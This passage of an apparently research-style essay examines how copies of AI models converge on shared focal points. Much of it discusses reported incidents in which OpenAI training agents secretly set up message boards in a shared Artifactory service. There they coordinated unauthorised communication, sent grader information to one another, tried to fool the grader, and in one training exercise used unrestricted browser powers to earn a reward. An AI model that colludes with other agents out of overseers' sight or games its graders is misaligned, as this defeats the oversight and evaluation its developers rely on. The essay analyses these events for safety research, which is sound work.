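In their main experiment, Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the 28 questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham. They ran each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options. The table gives the average coordination index for people and for the larger Llama (Meta) and Qwen (Alibaba) models without special prompting.

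| | Picking | Guessing | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam:** people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Llama | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Qwen | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham:** people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Llama | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Qwen | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

In Amsterdam, the Llama and Qwen models both did better than people on every task. In Nottingham, the Llama models were still ahead, but Qwen was level with people at matching. When the researchers pooled seven models from three families, people did clearly better than the models at guessing and matching in Nottingham, partly because different models tend to settle on different answers.

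The models' advantage is mostly in the picking column, where nobody was trying to agree. Models already agreed a good deal there, while people hardly agreed at all. A reason to match raised the human score by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, compared with 0.22 and 0.29 for Llama and 0.15 in both for Qwen.

Compared with people, the models did worst on three of the Nottingham questions. When people had to match on one of five times of the week, they overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, but the models split between two answers. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, most people chose Florida, while the models tended to take whichever was listed first. On the question about prizes, people scored 4.33 when matching. The models scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.80 they scored when they picked without trying to match.

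Telling the models what to look for helped, but the advice that worked depended on the question. When the prompt told them to think about what was culturally relevant in Nottingham, they almost always chose Saturday night. The same advice did not help with the five place names, where the models did better when the prompt recommended the most distinctive option. Nearly all of them then chose Ontario, the only place outside the United States. With the prizes, recommending the most distinctive option led the models to favour "win nothing", the answer a team reasoner might give, whereas people had chosen money.

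Extra reasoning did not improve matching and sometimes made it worse. When Aharon and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it often wrote long justifications and then took the first option on the list. Because the researchers had shuffled the lists, this habit could not produce agreement between runs that had different orders. However, copies that took the first option from lists in the same order would agree every time.

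Models also choose by features that few people would notice. Asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people who were picking or guessing mostly took 2000. Many models took 1979 because it is the only prime number in the set. That makes it unique in Schelling's sense, but choosing it works only with a partner who is likely to spot this. A copy of the model may well do so, though a person probably wouldn't.

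In an informal test, five models from different companies (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) answered 75 short prompts, such as "a capital in Europe". They were told to match one another's answers, and each earned a point for every other model that gave the same answer, up to 4 points per prompt. GPT-5 did best, averaging 1.84 points, and the others averaged between 1.64 and 1.71. On average, two models agreed about 43% of the time. All five answered "Paris" for the capital and "pond" for a minor lake, but they did not all agree on an island or a moon.

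One objection is that the test shows only a shared bias. The models learned from much of the same text, so they might have given the same answers without trying to match. The author replied that the models' written reasoning shows them trying. On the prompt "an island", for example, Claude described the task as a coordination game and said it was looking for a Schelling point, although the instructions never used that term.

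The reply shows that Claude understood the game, but not that this understanding produced the matches. The five models failed to agree on some prompts, including the island prompt. Measuring how much the reasoning contributed would require giving the models the same prompts without mentioning other players, a baseline the author acknowledged was missing.

Ballestero and colleagues ran that comparison with other questions and models. The informal test's 43% lies between their rates for different models with and without a reason to match, so it could arise with or without focal reasoning. Their results give better evidence that models can reason focally. When models were asked to name any letter, "e" was their fifth most common choice, but when they were rewarded for matching, it made up half of all answers. "E" is the most common letter in English text, so it is an easy choice to justify and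 to expect from others. Gemma 3 27B, however, agreed with its own copies 92% of the time in both conditions, which left almost no room for strategy to raise its score.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests based on game theory, includes a similar example of explicit reasoning. In one scenario, two hospitals that cannot communicate must each choose a system called Alpha or Beta, and both do well if they choose the same one. The model chose Alpha because it comes first in the alphabet and in the description, and added that the other hospital's manager was probably "reasoning the same way". Alphabetical order is a safer guide than position on a list because it stays the same when the list is shuffled.

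In all these experiments except the picking tasks, the researchers told the models that matching was the goal. The wiki game of Tan and colleagues is closer to what unsupervised agents face, since the instructions forbade sharing answers and gave no example of a page title. Half of the titles that Qwen3-8B copies chose restated the question. Copies that departed from this wording could miss each other because of capitalization alone. About 12% of their titles ended in "construction share" and another 12% in "Construction Share", which mean the same thing but led to different wiki pages. Sugden's point about labels applies literally here, because copies can agree on what a place is without agreeing on its name.

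The prohibition affected where the copies went. When Tan and colleagues removed it from the prompt, Qwen3-8B copies chose matching titles almost twice as often, while Gemma copies matched less often. Which option stands out therefore depends on the whole description of the situation, including parts that aren't about where to go.

### Whether a weakness can be a focal point

Travellers know about Grand Central before they need a place to meet, but an agent has to discover a weakness before choosing it as a meeting place. A hard-to-find flaw is therefore a poor focal point for strangers, because many of them will miss it. An overly generous permission that every user has is more promising because more searchers will notice it, but it may not be unique. METR found that OpenAI's agents had passed messages through several features of Artifactory, none of which stood out as the single obvious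 choice.

A weakness also attracts agents that aren't trying to meet each other. An agent trying to cheat on a task will go wherever cheating looks possible, so a place may be obvious to every searcher even if none of them chose it as a focal point.

Some features could lead an agent to expect others at a particular place. The only service that every agent can reach stands out like the single house on Schelling's map. A list sorted by a fixed rule has the same first entry for every reader, so the top is a natural place to look. Signs of earlier use can also guide an agent, although it is then following precedent rather than guessing.

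The reasoning OpenAI published from its agents gives some idea of the order of their thoughts. The agent that left the first known note, on 12 May, was thinking about other agents before it had been in touch with any. OpenAI quotes its message as "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The agent was guessing that someone might see the note. OpenAI's account does not describe it comparing Artifactory with other places or asking where another agent would expect to find a note.

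A second agent from the same training experiment needed the same file the next day. OpenAI had given that experiment controlled access to the web, so the agent searched the web for the file and then searched the Hugging Face site, which it suspected was the source of the exercise. OpenAI does not mention it looking in Artifactory for a note. If Artifactory had been a focal point for agents in that position, we would expect this agent to have looked there. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the prediction that visits spread out when agents have somewhere else to go.

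The agent that founded the main July board came closer to focal reasoning. It had gone to Artifactory only to cheat, but hours later it wrote that "we could leave/find messages" in folder names. The word "find" suggests it thought other agents might have had the same idea and already left something. If so, it was considering what others would do there before it had communicated with any of them.

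METR believes the founder began its first message with "zz" to put it at the top of the sorted list. If so, the founder also chose based on what others would notice, but it made one spot conspicuous and did not have to guess which spot already was.

The agents that came after it seem to have been surprised. One wrote "OH MY GOD!", and METR quotes another that began with "Whoa!" and seemed astonished that some of the messages might be meant for it. Someone who goes to Grand Central to meet another person should not be amazed to find them there, so the surprise suggests that these agents had not been looking for others. They then read the messages and copied the method, which did not require guessing where other agents might be.

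This evidence is incomplete because METR could quote only a few passages, and it chose them to explain the incident, not to test for focal reasoning. The published passages may leave out some agents that went to Artifactory hoping to find others. Researchers could check this by recording, for each transcript, whether the agent first mentioned other agents before or after it began exploring the service.

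The earlier boards were in use while the July model trained, so its copies may have learned from them that agents leave things in Artifactory. The founder wrote as if the idea had just occurred to it, but a model can pick up a habit in training without remembering how. If such a habit sent agents to Artifactory, the place stood out to them because of what earlier copies had done, even after the notes were gone.

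After the agents made contact, METR recorded something close to an experiment in focal reasoning. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, and announced it on the board, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, another agent created a similar folder, apparently independently, and called it an inbox. Within minutes, it tried to leave a reply in the inbox of an agent working on the same task, but that agent had not created one. The practice began to spread later that day, when an agent looked at an existing inbox and deliberately copied the pattern. By 13 July, the board held about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes.

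## Why copies of one policy act alike, and what likeness cannot do

The agent that looked for a colleague's inbox on 10 July seems to have expected another agent with the same task to have the same idea. It was wrong that time, but instances of one model often make the same choice, so many of them can end up in one place without planning to. Making the same choice helps much less once they are there, because working together usually means doing different things.

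### How a rare habit draws a crowd

Suppose that each instance independently goes to place *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. Two instances both go to the first place with probability *p*₁², both go to the second with probability *p*₂², and so on. The probability that they go to the same place is therefore

*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ².

This sum is the agreement rate, which was 0.54 for the policy that chose among three pages. It is large only when the policy puts most of its probability on a few places, so sharing a policy helps two instances meet only if that policy has strong preferences. If a policy spreads its choices evenly over 100 places, the sum is 100 × 0.01², or 0.01, and two copies meet no more often than two unrelated agents picking among those places at random.

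With thousands of instances, even a weak preference is enough to bring several to the same place. On average, *N* × *p*ᵢ of *N* instances visit place *i*. Suppose an operator launches 20,000 instances, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of visiting a particular part of a shared service during its run. About 20 instances will go there (20,000 × 0.001), although the chance that any two particular instances both do is only one in a million. The two figures are consistent because 20,000 instances form about 200 million pairs.

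In about 19 of every 20 launches, between 12 and 29 instances would visit. The chance of fewer than two visitors is less than one in 20 million. Even if each instance went there only once in 12,000 runs, there would still be an even chance of at least two visitors.

An operator could easily miss such a habit beforehand. Someone who watched 100 trial runs of the one-in-a-thousand policy would have about a 90% chance of seeing no visits. The rate in the OpenAI case may have been much higher, at up to 60 agents in every thousand.

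The average number of visitors doesn't depend on the instances being alike. If 20,000 different models had an average 0.1% chance of visiting, they would also produce about 20 visitors. The chance depends partly on the place, since some weaknesses are far easier to find than others. When instances share a policy, a change to it affects all of them at once, and so does a change in circumstances they all face. If a broken download server raised each instance's chance from 0.1% to 5%, the expected number of visitors would rise from 20 to 1,000.

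### How repetitive models are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models repeat themselves. They had each model respond 50 times to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind people make to chatbots, such as writing a motto for a social media page. They then converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where identical answers score 1.

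When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, even though the researchers had set the models to vary their output a good deal. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

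Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, got almost the same result with 15 newer models, an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from one model, but disputed what it means. Answers to one request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they score high even when their ideas differ. Pairs of answers with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief, typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original data, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Some of the repetition is therefore real, but the similarity scores exaggerate it.

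Counting ideas gives a better sense of how often copies would choose the same one. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what time was compared to in each of 750 answers. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Some answers gave several metaphors, but of the 617 that gave only one, 85% used a river. Two of those single-metaphor answers picked at random would both use a river with probability 0.85², or about 0.72.

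These answers came from all 15 models, so the agreement cannot be due only to copies sharing a policy. People might be just as predictable, since the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of the ones they received. They also note that identical answers are common whenever a question has few likely answers, as when people complete the phrase "as busy as a". Agents at a bottleneck also have few options, so they will often make the same choice even if their policy has no strong preference.

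A metaphor is one short answer, while an agent's run can include thousands of actions. If two copies agreed on each step with probability 0.8, they would take the same 20 steps in a row only about 1% of the time. But to meet, they only need to visit the same place at some point. An agent with a 0.5% chance of trying a shared service at each step has about a 63% chance of trying it at least once in 200 steps (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Longer runs therefore make it more likely that both copies visit a given place, even though their paths are less likely to match. This fits OpenAI's finding that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to join the board.

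### What training gave every instance

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights so that actions from high-scoring attempts become more probable. Later instances all start from the adjusted weights, so a trick that worked for one instance becomes more likely in all of them. If training raised the chance of an instance showing some habit from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the expected number showing it in a launch of 20,000 instances would rise from 0.2 to 20.

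OpenAI searched its training records for the origins of the message boards. The company trains its leading models to work in groups using an official tool that lets an agent start a few helpers and exchange messages with them. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised their own channels during training, and the training then reinforced this behavior. OpenAI believes the behavior grew out of the group training, where collaboration was useful.

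The company also measured the rate of unauthorised communication over one training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the July activity. The overall rate stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

The evidence for the increase is better than the evidence for its cause. OpenAI describes no comparison with a model that skipped the group exercises, so its explanation is a plausible guess. Training had also rewarded agents for exploring places they weren't meant to use. In one exercise, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular update time, but the site had no control for setting it. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser had unrestricted powers over the computer, and used them to change the time, which earned it a reward. OpenAI found that such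 probing became more common over a training run.

Probing brings agents to a shared service even if they have no interest in communicating, and a habit of improvising channels makes them more likely to leave a message once there. The published graphs don't show how much each habit contributed in July.

The same weights can also behave very differently under other instructions. OpenAI reports that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it later repeated the ExploitGym tasks with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This test measured break-ins, and the effect on message boards may differ. But the result suggests that the July agents acted alike partly because they worked under the same light instructions.

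### Reasoning about one's own copies

Copies can act alike without thinking about each other, the way two alarm clocks set for seven ring together. Philosophers have studied a different situation, in which someone knows that another party reasons just as they do and takes this into account when deciding.

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) describes a version in which two prisoners in separate rooms may each take $1,000 or decline it. If one declines, the other receives a million dollars. The table gives the first prisoner's payoff, then the second's.

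| | Second prisoner declines | Second prisoner takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **First prisoner declines** | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
| **First prisoner takes the $1,000** | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

Each prisoner is $1,000 better off taking the money, whatever the other does. If both take it for this reason, they get $1,000 each, when they could have had $1 million each.

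In *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, the cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1983) argued that the two should decline. If both are rational and know it, they will make the same choice, and they do better if both decline than if neither does. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. But when he put a similar dilemma to 20 of his friends, 14 chose the selfish option.

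Lewis connected the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a person can take or leave $1,000, and also gets a million dollars if a reliable predictor foresaw that they would leave it. Lewis observed that one way to predict a person's choice is to put a replica of them in the same position and see what it does. A fellow prisoner is a rough replica, so the other prisoner's choice serves as the prediction. Lewis's examples of possible replicas include a pattern of bits in a computer, and a second instance of a model is close to that.

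The replica doesn't have to be a good one for the puzzle to arise. Let *A* be the probability that the other prisoner takes the money, given that the first takes it, and let *B* be the probability that the other declines, given that the first declines. On the view that people should choose whatever goes with the best expected result, taking is worth

$1,000 + (1 − *A*) × $1,000,000,

and declining is worth *B* × $1,000,000. Declining comes out ahead when *A* + *B* is greater than 1.001, which means that the average of *A* and *B* must exceed 0.5005. The two prisoners need to be only slightly more alike than chance.

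Lewis himself would have taken the money, however alike the prisoners were, because one prisoner's choice has no effect on the other's. Declining may be good evidence that the other prisoner has declined too, but it doesn't cause him to decline, just as carrying an umbrella is evidence of rain but doesn't cause it. This is the position of causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best effects.

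Leslie (1991) replied that for an exact double the distinction loses its practical importance. He imagined a double in another half of the universe who would throw a stone if he did, and he described throwing his own stone as "quasi-causing" the double's throw. Quasi-causing isn't true causation, he wrote, but it is just as good for making sure that something gets done. The dispute is about what "making sure" should mean, so measuring more accurately how alike the parties are would not settle it.

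Unlike exact doubles, instances of a language model each make their own random draws. Lewis noted that his puzzle disappears if both prisoners tend to choose at random. Suppose an instance knows that its policy declines the money with probability *q*. Another instance then declines with probability *q* whatever the first one does, so *A* is 1 − *q*, *B* is *q*, and their average is one half. That is below Lewis's threshold, so both theories recommend taking the money.

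An instance can learn about its copies from its own choice only if it is unsure what its policy is. Suppose it thinks the policy is equally likely to decline 10% or 90% of the time. If it then declines, it should consider the 90% policy more likely and expect a copy to decline too. The probability that the two choose alike is 0.1² + 0.9², or 0.82.

Copies can meet regardless of which theory is right. Each of the 20 visitors in the earlier example could have come for its own purposes without knowing it had copies. Even when instances want to meet, the two theories usually agree. Under both, a friend who expects the other at the Anchor should go there, because meeting there requires no sacrifice.

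The theories could disagree about whether an instance should take a risk to help its copies, and some of OpenAI's agents did take one. METR describes agents that set up scripts to send information about the grader to the others after their own runs had ended. A mistake could have made these agents fail their tasks, and the scripts could not benefit them. In the reasoning METR reports, agents called this kind of help altruistic, appealed to fairness, or judged that they had little left to lose. People give the same reasons for helping, and these reasons don't rely on the idea that copies will choose alike.

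### Why identical parties cannot take different roles

Suppose the two friends have gone to different cafés, and at the end of each hour each can stay or switch. The friends are identical and follow the same rule. They never meet if the rule is to stay, or if it is to switch, since they then trade places every hour. To meet, one has to stay while the other switches, but a rule with no randomness makes them both do the same thing.

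The computer scientist Dana Angluin proved a general result of this kind in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors* (1980), which studies networks of identical computers that have no names or numbers. Such computers might be connected in a ring, each to its two neighbours, and have to choose a leader. They start in the same state and run the same program in step, so they all send the same first messages, receive the same messages and move to the same next state. The same thing happens at every later step. If one computer ever declares itself the leader, all the others do so at the same moment, whatever program they run.

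The computers can choose a leader if they are allowed to draw random numbers. Each draws one, and the computer with the highest number becomes the leader. Any that tie for first place draw again. Two computers drawing from 1 to 100 tie 1% of the time.

Copies of a language model also sample their outputs at random, so Angluin's result doesn't apply to them. But in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, copies agreed so often, even with no reason to match, that if they tried to break a tie by each naming something, they would often tie again.

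Hofstadter's column includes a dilemma that shows how hard the problem is even for perfect reasoners. A trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars, to be paid only if exactly one of them replies. If they all reason alike and conclude that they should reply, nobody wins. If they all conclude that they should not, nobody wins either. The best they can do with a common rule is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and reply on one particular number. The probability of exactly one reply is then

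20 × (1/20) × (19/20)¹⁹,

which is about 0.38. Superrational thinkers would lose the prize more often than not, while twenty people who could agree on a name beforehand would always win it.

The mathematician Steve Alpern founded a theory of how long two people take to find each other, which he set out in *The Rendezvous Search Problem* (1995). In the asymmetric version, they can agree beforehand who will do what. In the symmetric version, both must follow the same rule, which may involve tossing coins. The difference in meeting times between the versions shows how much longer the search takes when both people must follow the same rule.

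With two cafés and no agreed names for them, the asymmetric solution is for one friend to wait while the other looks. They meet in the first hour half the time and otherwise in the second, so they take 1.5 hours on average. In the symmetric version, friends who miss each other in the first hour meet in the next only if exactly one of them moves. If each moves with probability *m*, the chance of this is 2*m*(1 − *m*), which is never more than one half. The average is therefore 2 hours at best.

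The delay grows with the number of places. With *n* cafés, a friend who searches while the other waits needs about *n*/2 hours on average. For the case where both friends must follow the same rule, Edward Anderson and Richard Weber proposed one in *The Rendezvous Problem on Discrete Locations* (1990). Each friend randomly decides either to wait for a while or to tour the other places, and they meet after about 0.83*n* hours on average when *n* is large.

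A lasting message removes much of this disadvantage because it stays in place, like the friend who waits. The copies don't have to decide in advance who will wait, because they arrive at different times and whichever arrives first can leave the message.

### When copies need to spread out

In the El Farol problem, people enjoy going to a bar only if it isn't too crowded. If everyone expects it to be quiet, everyone goes and it is packed. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested language models on a version of this problem. Groups of three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request a unit of a shared resource that could serve only one or two of them. They couldn't communicate, but they saw how many had made requests in recent rounds.

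Mori and Johnson compared the agents with a simple random rule. If the resource can serve *C* out of *N* agents, each makes a request with probability *C*/*N*. With three agents and room for one, the rule overloads the resource in 7 rounds out of 27, or 26%. With four agents and room for two, it overloads the resource in 31% of rounds. Groups of smaller models overloaded it in 54% of rounds, and groups of larger models in 72.5%. Their explanation is that agents that see the same history and reason about it in similar ways tend to make requests at the same time.

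The random rule is a hard standard for the models to meet because it is designed to avoid overload, which was not their goal. They earned a point for requesting when there was room and a point for holding back when there wasn't. With three agents and room for one, independent players who care only about their own points are in equilibrium when each requests half the time, which overloads the resource in half of all rounds. The smaller models' 54% is close to that figure, so it may reflect the rewards more than similar reasoning. The larger models' 72.5% is harder to explain this way, although Mori and Johnson caution that their comparison of model sizes didn't control for every other difference.

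Some agents did settle into lasting habits. Mori and Johnson classed 27% of them as aggressive, 25% as conservative and 48% as opportunistic. A stable mixture of agents that usually request and agents that usually hold back could have solved the problem, but the groups didn't reach one that matched the available capacity. The researchers had given many agents personalities in their prompts, such as "cautious" or "contrarian", so the differences didn't all arise during play.

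### How OpenAI's agents divided the work

The July agents could take different roles because the evaluation had already given them different tasks and start times and left them with different amounts of budget. Many took names based on their task numbers. METR describes three agents whose names shared the number 23619 and ended in B, E and F, apparently because all three had the same task. When an agent arrived with the founder's task, it chose a name to distinguish itself from the founder.

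The newcomer became the leader of those two because it had the larger budget. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over its research because it could keep working for much longer. METR estimates that the newcomer sent about 20% of all assignments on the board on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. The agents it instructed often passed work on to others. Of 30 agents that METR chose at random, nine had received assignments that could be traced back to the newcomer.

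Some experiments could ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so the coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents near the end of their budgets and persuade them to volunteer. Recruiters also told agents that had already seen their flag by a forbidden route that they had nothing to lose. One agent with a very large budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment, but eventually decided that its own chances were "maybe already near zero".

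Despite these differences, agents repeated each other's work. The coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts". When it divided up one line of research, it listed the parts it would take, suggested others for a second agent, and asked that agent to avoid duplication. OpenAI writes that the models "stepped on each other's work", and quotes one agent's complaint that another agent's processes were blocking a queue and that the other agent had ignored requests to pause.

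The agents made rules to deal with this. A task could have an owner, and others could ask for a hold or veto a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. The teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Another agent announced a riskier plan but allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, too little time for anyone to answer.

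METR concludes that the agents together achieved several things that even a long-running agent probably could not have done alone, but says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to fool the grader.

The names also caused trouble, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had mixed up two names, accidentally posted as another agent and set off an unwanted action. Agents soon began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys, which let readers check that a message came from whoever had first claimed the key. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. Not every reader checked the signatures. METR found an agent that considered verifying a signature, ran the script it had received without checking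 it, and reported that it had acted on signed authority.

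## How often separate searchers find the same weakness

People who have never met also find the same flaws. In 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, within days of each other, although it had been there for years. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) calls this rediscovery. The two finders didn't share a policy, so AI instances would sometimes find the same weakness even if they weren't copies of one model. How often this happens depends on how much easier some weaknesses are to find than others.

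### Why strangers overlap

The theory comes from research on software that must not fail. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions, and use the majority's answer. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows when engineers can safely treat the failures as independent.

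Eckhardt and Lee defined θ(*x*) as the proportion of all the programs that programmers might write for a job that would fail on input *x*. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². For an input picked at random, the probability is the average of θ² over all the inputs. They proved that the failures are independent only if θ is the same for every input that can occur. Teams that never speak to each other therefore tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder for everyone.

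Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, write the result as

mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the overlap we would calculate if we assumed independence. The variance, which measures how widely θ spreads around its mean, is the amount by which that calculation would be too low.

Eckhardt and Lee wrote only about failing programs, but their arithmetic also applies, by analogy, to people or agents looking for weaknesses. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a searcher finds weakness *x*, and suppose a system has one weakness that is easy to find and three that are hard to find.

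| | Easy weakness | Each hard weakness | Average over all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one searcher finds it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Chance that two searchers both find it | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

If all four weaknesses were equally easy to find, with θ = 0.3, two searchers would both find a given one with probability 0.3², or 0.09. The actual average is 0.21, and the difference of 0.12 is the variance of θ. If one searcher has found a weakness, the other has a 0.21/0.3, or 70%, chance of having found it too, compared with 30% if all were equally easy to find.

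Two searchers can meet through any weakness they both find, even if neither knows that the other exists. If finding one weakness doesn't affect a searcher's chances of finding the others, the two share at least one with probability 1 − 0.19 × 0.99³, or about 82%. If all four weaknesses were equally easy to find, with the same average chance of being found, the figure would be 31%. The easy weakness accounts for nearly all of the difference.

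Littlewood and colleagues describe a 1980s experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

The value of θ depends on who is searching. For instances of one model on the same task, it is the proportion that would find the weakness. The more predictable the model, the closer each θ is to 0 or 1. When every θ is 0 or 1, θ² equals θ, and all instances find the same weaknesses. A weakness can have a high θ because anyone would notice it or because this particular model always looks there. The formula is the same in both cases, so we can't tell which one applies by counting shared finds among copies.

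### How often people rediscover flaws

In 2005, Ozment tested a claim by Eric Rescorla, another security researcher, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. Rescorla had argued that two people will rarely find the same software flaw, because there are so many flaws and people find them largely by chance.

The number of weaknesses doesn't by itself determine how many two searchers will both find, because some may be much easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 1,000 weaknesses and each searcher finds ten on average. If all are equally easy to find, two independent searchers share an average of only 0.1 finds. Now suppose ten of the weaknesses each have a 50% chance of being found, and the other 990 together supply the remaining five finds. Each searcher still finds ten on average, but the two now share about 2.5, or 25 times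 as many.

Ozment looked through Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 for flaws credited to more than one finder. To rule out collaboration, he checked the finders' published reports or wrote to them. Of the 182 flaws with a credited finder, at least 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. He thought this was an undercount, because few people report a flaw once it is public, and Microsoft may not have credited every repeat finder.

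Ozment suggested several reasons for the overlap. Searchers use similar tools, and the part of a program that matters for security may be small. When someone discovers a new type of flaw, or finds that a neglected kind of software is vulnerable, others look for more examples. A new product also has obvious flaws that many users will run into. In a later paper, *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Ozment criticised researchers for assuming that people discover flaws independently.

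Herr and colleagues collected a much larger set of records, mainly of the most serious flaws. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it.

| Software | Years | Flaws | Rediscovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone software) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (web browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
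| OpenSSL (encryption) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| **All four** | | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The repeat reports clustered on certain flaws, as the Eckhardt and Lee model predicts. If duplicates had arrived at random and at the same rate for every Chrome flaw, about 6% of the rediscovered flaws would have had two or more duplicates. The actual share was about 20%. The expected share was 7% for Firefox and 12% for Android, but the actual share was about 30% for both. One flaw in the data had 11 duplicates. Herr and colleagues suggest that flaws found repeatedly are shallower than others. Some may also have stayed unfixed longer, giving more people time to report them.

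These rates measure the chance that at least one other searcher reports a flaw before the developer announces a fix, not the chance that two particular people find the same flaw. If 100 other people were looking, each would need only about a 0.14% chance of finding a given flaw to produce a rate of 12.7%. A launch of thousands of instances is more like the whole community of searchers than like a pair.

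An early version of the study mistakenly counted some cases in which Google's automatic testing system, ClusterFuzz, reported the same Chrome flaw twice. Herr and colleagues removed these, as well as repeat reports from the same person. They kept cases in which ClusterFuzz and an outsider had found the same flaw, even if both had used the same tool. Running one model many times is more like the cases they removed, so their figures are little help in estimating how often one searcher finds the same flaw again.

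### Why the rates differ

A third study found much less rediscovery. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined a small private collection of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers can use before the software's developer learns of them. According to Herr and colleagues, the RAND researchers found that on average 5.76% of these flaws were rediscovered publicly within a year, and less than 1% within 90 days.

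The RAND study counted a zero-day in its collection only after it became public, while Herr and colleagues counted a second report to the developer even if the public didn't know about the flaw. Herr and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the two studies' results to such differences in data and method.

The flaws probably differed too. Developers fix the flaws that people report, so a collection of flaws kept secret for years will have lost many of the easy-to-find ones, while a developer's list of reported flaws includes them. Zero-days last an average of 6.9 years between private discovery and public disclosure, according to a RAND press release quoted by the security company Flashpoint.

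Ablon, Herr and colleagues offered two explanations for a low rate of rediscovery in their joint presentation, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*. The flaws may be so numerous that searchers seldom pick the same one, or each may be hard to find. Either would mean that θ in the model is low for nearly every flaw, so searchers who found such flaws would rarely meet at them.

The rates also depend on the length of time covered. RAND's figure is for one year, and a steady 5.76% a year would add up to about 34% over seven years. The figures from Herr and colleagues cover however long each fix took. In Ozment's 14 cases, Microsoft took between 43 and 758 days to release a fix, and a slow fix leaves more time for a second report.

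Several of the Android duplicates involved Stagefright, a set of flaws in the code that handles media files. Stagefright received wide publicity in 2015, which probably sent many researchers to the same code, so their finds were less independent than the word "rediscovery" suggests.

Record-keeping can change the result even for the same software. In an earlier study, Matthew Finifter and colleagues found a rate of 4.6% for Chrome, less than half the later figure. OpenSSL's low rate is based on only 57 flaws and leaves out Heartbleed, its best-known rediscovery, because the project credited only Mehta in its records.

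### What AI searches show so far

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two ways of using AI agents to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. In one, copies of Claude Mythos Preview worked separately, each on its own assigned section of the code. In the other, 45 copies got the same prompt and a shared forum, and could search wherever they liked. The separate agents found 21 flaws and the group found 266, including 12 that the separate agents also found.

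Those 12 make up 57% of the shorter list but less than 5% of the longer one. Much of the difference is because about half of the group's finds were outside the core code that the separate agents had to search.

The group found 57% of the flaws that the separate agents found. If all the flaws in the core code had been equally easy to find, this would suggest that the group had found about 57% of them, and new finds should have become noticeably rarer as the search went on. Anthropic reports that the group kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate. One explanation is that both methods found the easier flaws and left many harder ones. The group could also have kept up its pace by moving to other code, and the figures can't rule that out.

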